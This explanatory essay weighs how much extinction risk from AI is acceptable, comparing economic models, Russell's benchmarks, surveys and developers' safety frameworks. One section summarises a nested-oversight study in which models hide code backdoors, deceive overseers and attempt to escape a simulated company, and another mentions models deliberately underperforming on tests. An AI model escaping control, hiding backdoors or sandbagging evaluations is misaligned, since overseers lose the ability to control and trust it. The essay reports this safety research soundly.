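| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, half the death rate |
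| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does, so they can justify a much larger risk. Nearly all of the 29% comes from longer lives. At a γ of 2, halving the death rate with no extra growth would still justify a risk of about 26%.

These figures are of limited use as a standard because they assume a choice between AI now and no AI ever. Jones acknowledges that it may be better to wait until people have made the technology safer. If ten years of safety work would remove the risk, then on the assumptions behind the 29% figure, waiting would be better whenever the present risk was above about 6%. If AI brought only faster growth, that threshold would fall to about 1.6%. A planner who would accept a 20% risk rather than give up AI forever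 should therefore not accept it to get AI a decade sooner.

The model also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones points out that many people instinctively disagree, and that following this instinct could lower the acceptable risk. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth* goes further, objecting that the paper ignores the true arguments against extinction and so "massively overvalues" options that risk it.

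### A much stricter result

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, first circulated in 2025, Growiec and Prettner (2026) find that a planner would tolerate very little extinction risk once the curvature parameter is above 1. They assume that AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, and they discount future welfare by 3% a year. The highest acceptable one-off risk is then 45% at a curvature of 1, 0.28% at 1.5 and about 0.001% at 2. (One passage gives 0.0028% for a curvature of 1.5, but the results table and later discussion give 0.28%.) They consider 1.5 realistic and conclude that a planner would probably avoid such AI unless it was "almost" completely safe.

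Curvature alone cannot explain these results, because at a curvature of 2 Jones accepts 4.9%, more than 4,000 times as much. The results differ mainly because the models assume different values for being alive. Jones bases this value on the values that policymakers place on a life. Growiec and Prettner set it at zero at a subsistence level of consumption and above zero at higher levels. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that subsistence level. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption at a curvature of 1.5 and about 47,000 years at 2, compared with six years in Jones's model.

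People who are already that far above subsistence have almost nothing to gain from further growth. Keeping Growiec and Prettner's growth and discount rates but valuing a year of life at six years of consumption raises the acceptable risk to about 16% at a curvature of 1.5 and 8% at 2. Their very low figures therefore result mostly from the subsistence level they chose, rather than from ordinary risk aversion. With logarithmic utility, a year of life in their model is worth about 11 years of consumption, which is much closer to Jones's figure, so the two models give similar results. Growiec and Prettner warn that applying standard utility functions to extinction is "uncharted territory".

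They also estimate an acceptable yearly risk, which is easier to compare with the benchmarks. In this version, the risk rises as people get richer but then levels off. At a curvature of 1.5, the planner accepts AI only if the risk levels off at no more than about 1 in 11,000 a year. That is very close to HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 for the public, but the match is a coincidence, because the model's figure depends on the same high value of life. With logarithmic utility, the planner would accept a risk of 1.7% a year.

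### How future generations change the result

At a discount rate of 3% a year, everything after the next 196 years makes up about 0.3% of total welfare. At a curvature of 1.5, Growiec and Prettner's planner would therefore accept an AI that was certain to kill everyone, provided it did so at least 196 years after taking over. Someone who thinks that people born in 200 years matter as much as people alive today would reject this conclusion.

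If AI brings only wealth, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk. When Jones lowers his discount rate by about 1.5 percentage points, the risk worth taking for unlimited consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% at a γ of 2. The acceptable risk approaches zero as the discount rate does. Ordinary growth would eventually make people almost as well off, so AI would only bring the gain forward, while extinction would take everything from all later generations.

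If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. With so little discounting, the extra people outweigh almost everything else. In his simpler case, the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long, so the population doubles. A planner who counts every year of life equally would then accept a 50% risk of extinction.

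These results again assume that the choice is now or never. For someone who cares about a very long future, a ten-year delay matters little, because nearly all the people who would benefit from longer lives have not been born yet. Concern for future generations is therefore a strong reason to wait if waiting would make AI safer, even if it could justify a large gamble when waiting would achieve nothing.

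### The ordinary case for prevention

Counting future lives in full can also lead to extreme caution, such as Kent's limit of 1 in 10 billion trillion. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, say that this kind of argument "overshoots" because governments that followed it would have to impose extreme costs on people today for tiny reductions in existential risk, which voters would not accept. But they think governments should spend far more on prevention even if future generations count for nothing.

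They start from Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% existential risk from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics, and a 5% risk of full-scale nuclear war. Together these give about a 17% chance of a global catastrophe, which they define as killing at least 5 billion people. If the risk is constant, that is about 1.85% per decade. With a world population of 9 billion, each American then has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

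US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety policies. At that value, lowering every American's risk of death by one in a million is worth $10 a person, or $3.4 billion for the whole country. A collider with a 2-in-100-million chance of killing everyone would need to bring Americans at least $68 million of benefits to justify the risk to them alone. Under this method, both risks count, and either is acceptable if its benefits are worth at least the amount calculated.

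*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) applies the same reasoning to AI, assuming that people will build it anyway. Jones compares AI's risk with that of Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans responded to the pandemic by cutting back their economic activity, which cost nearly 4% of GDP. If a life is valued at $10 million, each person should be willing to pay $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person, to remove a 1% risk of death.

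How much to spend also depends on how much the spending reduces risk. In his main case, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over the next decade. Unlimited spending could remove half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the planner also counts one future generation as large as the present one, the best level rises to 29.5% of GDP.

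Jones's inputs are guesses, so he ran the model 10 million times with different values. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In a third of the runs it was zero, usually because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. Despite the average, then, there is a real possibility that the money would be wasted. Early spending could be worthwhile partly because it would show whether safety work is effective.

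The model also gives a threshold for acceptable risk in the regulators' sense. With the main case's inputs, spending stops being worthwhile when the risk is below roughly 0.3% over the decade, or about 1 in 3,000 a year. This limit is much looser than the asteroid test, and it depends on safety work being expensive. A cheap precaution would be worth taking against a much smaller risk. The model therefore resembles the ALARA duty more than a dose limit. In the main case, a risk of 0.67% remains. No amount of spending could remove 0.5 percentage points of this, and the other 0.17 would cost too much to remove. Jones does not claim that AI is worth building at that risk.

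### Aaronson's 2%

Some people state directly how much risk they would take. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept for the sake of advanced AI, and gave his own as 2%. The LessWrong post describes Jones's model as a way to calculate this number. Aaronson's 2% is close to the model's figure for a planner with a γ of 3 who expects faster growth but no medical benefits.

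According to Häggström, Aaronson argues instead that humanity faces many other threats even without advanced AI, and that the hope of AI saving people from them is worth a 2% risk. This argument is better than the one from dominant risk because it depends on AI reducing the other dangers.

It would have to reduce them a great deal, however. Ord's estimates put the existential risk from natural hazards other than pandemics at about 1 in 10,000 a century, so an AI that removed them completely would take about 20,000 years to offset a one-off risk of 2%. The argument therefore depends on dangers that people create. Ord puts the existential risk over the next century at 3% from engineered pandemics and 0.1% from nuclear war. To offset the 2% risk within the century, AI would have to remove almost two-thirds of the combined risk from these two dangers. It could do so over a longer period if the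 protection lasted and the dangers would otherwise have continued.

AI could also make those dangers worse. Growiec and Prettner agree that it might design vaccines or enforce nuclear disarmament, but say it might equally design deadly pathogens or help a nuclear conflict escalate. They think the risk from AI without reliable safeguards is several orders of magnitude greater than the background risk it could remove. On this view, the 2% is the wrong figure to debate, because the actual risk is far higher.

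Häggström does not give his own Faust parameter, but he says it is well below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He also warns against applying a figure like 2% separately to every new AI model. If one company may take a 2% risk with one release, it may presumably do the same with its next release, and so may its competitors. After a few dozen releases, he writes, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. The chance of survival falls below half at the 35th release, since 0.98³⁵ is about 0.49.

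Aaronson's 2% covers AI development as a whole, so this objection applies only to the careless use of that number for each release. For the total risk to stay within 2% over 35 releases, each release could carry a risk of only about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,700. The calculation assumes that each release brings a new and independent danger. If two models are almost identical and the first has done no harm, the risk from the second may be much lower.

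Even if each release brought large benefits, society would have reason to accept less risk each time. In the version of Jones's model where the danger continues and γ is 2, the planner stops after a few years because people have become richer and have more to lose. Someone who accepts a 2% risk for the first large improvement in living standards should therefore not automatically accept another 2% for the next.

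### What people say in surveys

The public's tolerance for extinction risk is harder to establish than its fears. In a survey from *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), respondents used a slider from 0% to 100% to estimate how likely AI was to cause human extinction "in the next decade or two". They also rated how serious extinction would be for society, from negligible to catastrophic, and chose whether society should accelerate AI progress, keep its current rate, slow it down or pause it indefinitely.

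None of these questions measures how much risk a person would accept. Someone who thinks that extinction has a 5% chance may consider this risk acceptable in exchange for cures and wealth, or may consider it outrageous. Combining a person's answers would reveal slightly more. A respondent who chose 5% would seem to tolerate at least that much risk if they wanted to keep the current pace, and less if they wanted an indefinite pause. But people may want to slow AI down for other reasons, such as its effect on jobs, or to continue because they expect other countries to do so anyway.

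A survey of how much risk people would tolerate would have to specify the benefit, the period, and whether the alternative was to wait or to give up the technology. In the economic models, at a γ of 2, a planner offered only faster growth would accept a 4.9% risk if the alternative was never to have AI, but only about 1.6% if ten years of work could make it safe. If a poll left out the alternative, two respondents with the same values could give different answers because they had imagined different alternatives.

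## The benchmarks applied to artificial intelligence

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, has given a figure for the extinction risk he thinks people would accept from the technology. He was testifying on 2 December 2025, before the trial in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes the exchange. Russell was asked whether anyone had a scientifically reliable way to estimate the extinction risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental work. He replied that the risk should be comparable to or lower than the background risk "from asteroids and so on", which he put at about 1 in 100 million a year.

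The jury probably never heard this figure. The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a doomer in court* reports that OpenAI tried to block Russell's testimony, although Altman and Russell had both signed a 2023 statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The judge kept the subject out of the trial, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios*. Russell still testified as Musk's expert witness, but ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) reports that he talked about discrimination, lost jobs and the race between companies.

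### Which asteroids, and whose acceptance

Russell's limit equals the long-run rate at which 10 km asteroids hit the Earth. It is ten times looser than the asteroid test discussed at the colliders, and it allows 80 expected deaths a year in a population of 8 billion. The asteroids now in orbit pose a risk of about 1 in 15 billion a year over the coming century, and by that measure the limit is 150 times too loose. But "and so on" might include supervolcanoes. Ord's total for natural hazards other than pandemics is 1 in 1 million a year, which would make the limit 100 times too strict.

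Russell also described his figure as what "the human race would accept as reasonable". This is a claim about people's attitudes to risk rather than about the risk from asteroids, and there is little evidence for it. Respondents to the 2024 survey on AI and extinction estimated how likely extinction was, not how much risk they would accept. Cold War governments ran far larger risks of catastrophe, but it is doubtful that their citizens accepted them.

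### From a reactor meltdown to extinction

Russell has a second way to reach a similar number, which he explained to Whitworth in late 2025 in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*. If a nuclear meltdown is acceptable at 1 in 10 million a year, he said, extinction is acceptable only at 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion.

Nuclear reactors are in one way a better comparison than asteroids, because people build them for a benefit and regulators decide how safe they must be. Koch reports in *Germansplaining* that Russell himself made this point at a conference in Munich, saying that people accept the risk of a meltdown because the benefit is clear and the safeguards can be quantified.

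Russell's starting figure varies. In Munich he put the acceptable risk of a meltdown at 1 in a million a year. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he said that European plants must stay below 1 in 10 million, according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026). *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) cites an American limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for damage to a reactor's core, which is a less serious event if the containment building holds. Russell's method, applied to that figure, would allow an extinction risk of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million.

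The step from a meltdown to extinction is harder to defend. Russell makes the limit 10 to 100 times stricter, but extinction is far more than 100 times worse than a meltdown. If a meltdown killed 4,000 people, extinction would kill 2 million times as many, and holding expected deaths constant would require a limit of 1 in 20 trillion a year. Russell's range is a judgement that extinction deserves some extra margin, but it would still allow AI companies to impose far more expected deaths than the limit for a meltdown allows.

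### How far AI exceeds the limit

Russell told Whitworth that AI systems were "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". In Munich he said that the industry was off by a factor of 10 million, and in New Delhi by "a factor of 10 to 50 million". He compares his limit with estimates from people in the industry. Whitworth lists 25% from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, 20% from Musk and 10% from Sundar Pichai of Google. (The transcript of Russell's testimony attributes a 25% estimate to the economist Daron Acemoglu, possibly by mistake for Amodei.) In New Delhi, Russell said that engineers at AI companies had given him estimates of 60% or 70%.

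These estimates are not yearly rates, and most don't specify a period. A 10% risk is 10 million times the benchmark of 1 in 100 million a year only if the whole 10% falls within a single year. The lower multiples that Russell gave Whitworth are right if the 10% is spread over a century, at about 0.1% a year.

A few estimates do cover a stated period. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, discussed in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024), the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The table spreads each estimate evenly over its period.

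| Estimate of extinction from AI | Average yearly risk | Multiple of 1 in 100 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% within one year | 10% | 10 million |
| 25% within ten years | 2.8% | 2.8 million |
| 10% within ten years (Hubinger's minimum) | 1.0% | 1 million |
| 25% within a century | 0.29% | 290,000 |
| 10% within a century | 0.11% | 110,000 |
| 3% by 2100 (AI experts, 2022) | 0.04% | 39,000 |
| 0.38% by 2100 (superforecasters, 2022) | 0.005% | 4,900 |

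Every multiple is ten times higher against the stricter limit of 1 in a billion. Russell's multiples are therefore rough, but his conclusion does not depend on them. Even the superforecasters' median is thousands of times above his limit, and a 10% risk would have to be spread over more than 10 million years to meet it.

A yearly limit may be the wrong comparison if AI is a danger that humanity faces only once. Allowing AI a century's worth of asteroid risk would raise the limit to 1 in a million. A one-off risk of 10% would still be 100,000 times that limit.

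### What the Compton constant measures

The physicist Max Tegmark, who had estimated the risk of natural doomsday with Bostrom, wants AI companies to calculate the risk of catastrophe, as Arthur Compton did for the Manhattan Project. He told the Guardian that he had done a similar calculation for AI, and put the chance of an existential threat from a very advanced system at 90%. The article, *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), connects his calculation with the paper by Engels and colleagues, which Tegmark wrote with three of his students. The paper defines the "Compton constant" as the probability that people lose control of artificial superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human.

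The paper itself is about a specific safety method, in which a weaker AI that people trust supervises a stronger one that they do not. The researchers had language models play four games that stand in for this situation. Each model received a rating for how well it played as overseer and another for how well it resisted oversight. The ratings work as in chess, where a player rated *d* points below an opponent has a chance of winning of

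1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)).

A player 400 points behind wins 1 game in 11. The researchers then fitted lines to show how skill in each game grew with a model's general ability, measured by Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots.

They used these lines to study "nested" oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a still stronger one, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so three steps that each work 80% of the time all succeed only 51% of the time. The table gives their results for the best number of steps when the strongest system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

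| Game | What the overseer has to do | Oversight succeeds | Oversight fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | Judge which of two stronger models is arguing for the right answer | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy in a group of players | 13.5% | 86.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw that a stronger model has hidden in a program | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% | 90.6% |

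Tegmark's 90% probably comes from the last two rows of the table, since the paper gives no single figure. It holds only for certain games and a gap of 400 points. In Debate, the overseer fails only 48% of the time, about as often as a judge who guessed at random. The 90% also assumes that the AI wants to escape, because the researchers instructed it to, and that nested oversight is the only safeguard. To get the probability of extinction, one would have to multiply the probability of losing control by the chance that an escaped AI kills everyone, which the paper does not estimate.

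The games are also far from reality. In Wargames, the AI and its monitor each sent a list of planned actions to a third model, which narrated the results and decided after five rounds whether the AI had escaped. In 12% of the games, this narrator invented the same scientist, Dr Anya Sharma, for the AI to manipulate. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest attackers barely exceeded a 50% success rate against the weakest overseers, so the 90% failure rate seems to depend on extending the fitted lines beyond the models that played. Engels and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They call the work a first step and say that only more realistic tests would produce an estimate of the real risk.

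The paper's constant covers one instance of nested oversight, not a year, and the risk adds up if companies repeat the process with each new generation of AI. The paper therefore proposes a "control half-life", the time until the chance of having kept control falls to 50%. If a company went through the process once a year, the half-life would be 69 years with a 1% risk each time and less than four months with a 90% risk.

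### A calculation without a limit

According to Pearl Buck, Compton had a limit of about 3 in a million on the acceptable risk of catastrophe, and compared the calculated risk with it. Later accounts give different figures. Engels and colleagues put it at 3 in 100,000 and the Guardian at 1 in 3 million, a 90-fold difference. Tegmark has revived the calculation without the limit. He told the Guardian that companies "have to calculate the percentage", but a company could do that, publish a 5% chance of losing control, and still release its system.

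Tegmark hopes that if several companies agreed on an estimate of the risk, it would create the "political will" for global safety rules. A high estimate might well do that. But Aaronson, who would accept a 2% risk of extinction for the sake of advanced AI, could tell the companies to continue if their estimate were 1%. The benchmark for acceptable risk has to come from something other than the estimate. The paper mentions the American reactor limit and a limit for aircraft of one death per 100,000 flying hours as examples of numerical safety standards, but it doesn't propose one for AI.

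Companies cannot yet do the calculation. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which Tegmark helped to write, cites the work on nested oversight as an example of what researchers still need to study.

### Asteroids can be counted

Russell compares a limit based on measurements with estimates of AI risk that are mostly guesses. Narayanan and Kapoor think such estimates should play no part in policy. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only with a record of similar events, a reliable theory, or personal judgement backed by a good track record.

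Scientists can estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact from past impacts and physical theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the rate of large ones. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. No comparable record or theory exists for AI. People have used animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution as comparisons, but these provide no evidence about whether companies will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

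Estimates of the risk therefore rely on judgement, and forecasters disagree. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

Track records can't show whose estimates are right, because mistakes about rare events barely affect a forecaster's score. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters. One always gives the true probability, and the other does the same except that they never go below 1%, so they rate a one-in-a-million risk as 1 in 100. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show with confidence that the first is better. The same rule penalizes forecasters who give too low a probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to estimate high. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people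 who worry about AI are more likely to take up AI research or forecasting.

This is a strong objection to the multiples in the table above. If a 10% estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1,000, so could the claim that AI is a million times too dangerous. Russell largely agrees about the estimates. He testified that he could not tell where they came from and that the risk was very difficult to estimate, partly because nobody understands how the systems work. He and his critics disagree about what governments should do when nobody knows the risk.

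### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that those who want restrictions must justify them. They hold that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their view, governments should choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and should not restrict AI development.

Russell puts the burden of proof on the developer. In September 2026 he compared AI with aircraft and medicines, which companies may not sell until they have shown them to be safe (interview in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*). Häggström also thinks that developers should have to show that a system's risk is small before releasing it. On this view, unreliable estimates are a reason to wait, because a company that cannot say whether the risk is 10% or 1 in a billion has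 not shown that it is below 1 in 100 million.

The burden-of-proof reply answers part of the objection. The principle about freedom also counts against releasing a dangerous AI, which would severely limit what other people can do with their lives. Narayanan and Kapoor are less agnostic than their argument requires, because they expect restrictions on AI development to increase existential risk. A reader commented below the essay that uncertainty "cuts both ways", and if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to know whether restrictions would raise it.

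Nobody can demand proof of safety for everything. Ord and colleagues illustrated this with a dropped pencil, which nobody can prove harmless. The burden of proof should shift to the developer only once someone has described a credible route to disaster, and people disagree about whether that has happened. Sebastian Benthall argues that it has not. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (Benthall, 2026), he breaks risk down into a hazard, the things exposed to it and their vulnerability, and says that "AI" is too vague to count as a hazard.

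Russell accepts that nobody can describe the disaster in detail. He compares people to chimpanzees, who could not have worked out how humans might make them extinct because they have no idea what a nuclear weapon is. This is a fair reason not to feel safe, but it makes the developer's task different from the collider physicists'. The physicists could rule out their disaster by ruling out any one of five steps, from the existence of strange matter to the end of the planet. An AI company would have to show that its system has some general property that prevents every such disaster, such as reliably allowing people to switch it off.

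No company could meet Russell's limit with a safety argument at present. Even if the argument had only a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw, the yearly chance of extinction given a flaw would have to be below 1 in 100,000 to keep the total risk below 1 in 100 million a year. Anyone who takes the danger seriously would doubt that it is that low. Applied strictly, the limit amounts to a ban on the most advanced AI until the science improves a great deal. Russell would probably not object, since he told Whitworth that a safe superintelligent AI is possible, but that the path to it is long and difficult and companies are not on it.

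How much proof to demand for a restriction should also depend on how burdensome it is. A rule that delayed a few of the most powerful systems by a year would need less justification than a permanent ban, and Jones's model suggests that a delay is very valuable if it makes the technology safer. Russell has asked governments to set an acceptable level of risk "for each type of consequence" (NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*), which is more flexible than a single limit. Swiss and British regulators already do this for accidents, permitting lower probabilities for higher numbers of deaths. Limits for smaller disasters, such as an AI-assisted attack on communication networks, would at least apply to events that people can describe.

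### Consent

A benchmark as low as 1 in 100 million might matter less if people had agreed to a higher risk. Häggström opens his paper with a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks his passengers first, but Häggström writes that Altman has asked very few or perhaps none of the 8 billion people whose lives he may be risking.

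Häggström does not think that the medical idea of informed consent can simply be extended to AI. In medicine each patient can refuse, but if each person on Earth could veto a technology, hardly any large project would go ahead. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that without such a veto, the arrangement should not be called informed consent, since nobody could opt out. Häggström instead asks for collective consent through democracy, which would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it. He thinks neither condition is met at present. He adds that people should have a say even if nothing goes wrong, because AI companies' plans would transform work and most other parts of society.

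His proposal has the same gap as the Cold War argument from consent. An American election could authorise American companies, but most of the people at risk live elsewhere and would have no vote. Democratic consent would make a risk more legitimate, but it would not make the risk smaller or determine a particular limit. A well-informed majority might agree with Aaronson's 2%, and a minority who found that outrageous would be bound by that decision.

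Russell blames governments more than companies. In *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026), he calls it a "total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private companies gamble with everyone's lives. He believes the heads of the main AI companies would all like to "disarm" but cannot alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. If he is right, their decision to continue does not show that they find the risk acceptable, just as the superpowers' arsenals did not show that their governments were content with the risk of nuclear war.

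### What the developers' frameworks contain

The leading AI companies have written rules for when a model is too dangerous to release. Häggström describes the first version of OpenAI's rules, the 2023 Preparedness Framework. OpenAI tested each model for dangerous abilities in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and acting autonomously. It rated the model Low, Medium, High or Critical in each area. The highest of the four became the overall rating, which determined whether OpenAI could release the model. Anthropic and Google published similar frameworks.

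None of these first versions stated a tolerable probability of catastrophe. A rating such as High describes what a model can do, but the probability of a catastrophe also depends on whether the model or its users would try to cause one and whether the safeguards would fail. Two companies could therefore give their models the same rating while one ran a hundred times the risk of the other. OpenAI's 2025 revision kept this approach but reduced the number of ratings to two, High and Critical.

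When the companies do discuss likelihood, they tend to use words rather than numbers. OpenAI wrote in its 2023 report on GPT-4 that the model was "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and that fully understanding such risks would take further research. Häggström compares this to the last sentence of the Los Alamos report on igniting the atmosphere. "Probably" could mean 60% or 99.9%, and a reader can't apply any of the benchmarks without knowing which.

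The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also lets companies decide how much risk is acceptable and sets no maximum probability of catastrophe. Its safety chapter asks each developer to define its own risk tiers, based mainly on what models can do, and to explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

There is a reasonable case for limits based on capabilities. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies set a tolerable level of risk and use it to work out which capabilities are too dangerous. They recommend basing most decisions on the capabilities, however, because estimates of risk are so unreliable. The frameworks set limits on capabilities without first setting a tolerable level of risk. Testing for capabilities is not fully reliable either. Häggström points out that users kept discovering new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release,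 and that a capable model might deliberately do badly in a test.

A regulator who adopted Russell's limit would have to divide it among releases, because it covers the risk from all AI together. If five companies each released four major models a year, and each release added its own danger, the limit would be 1 in 2 billion per release.
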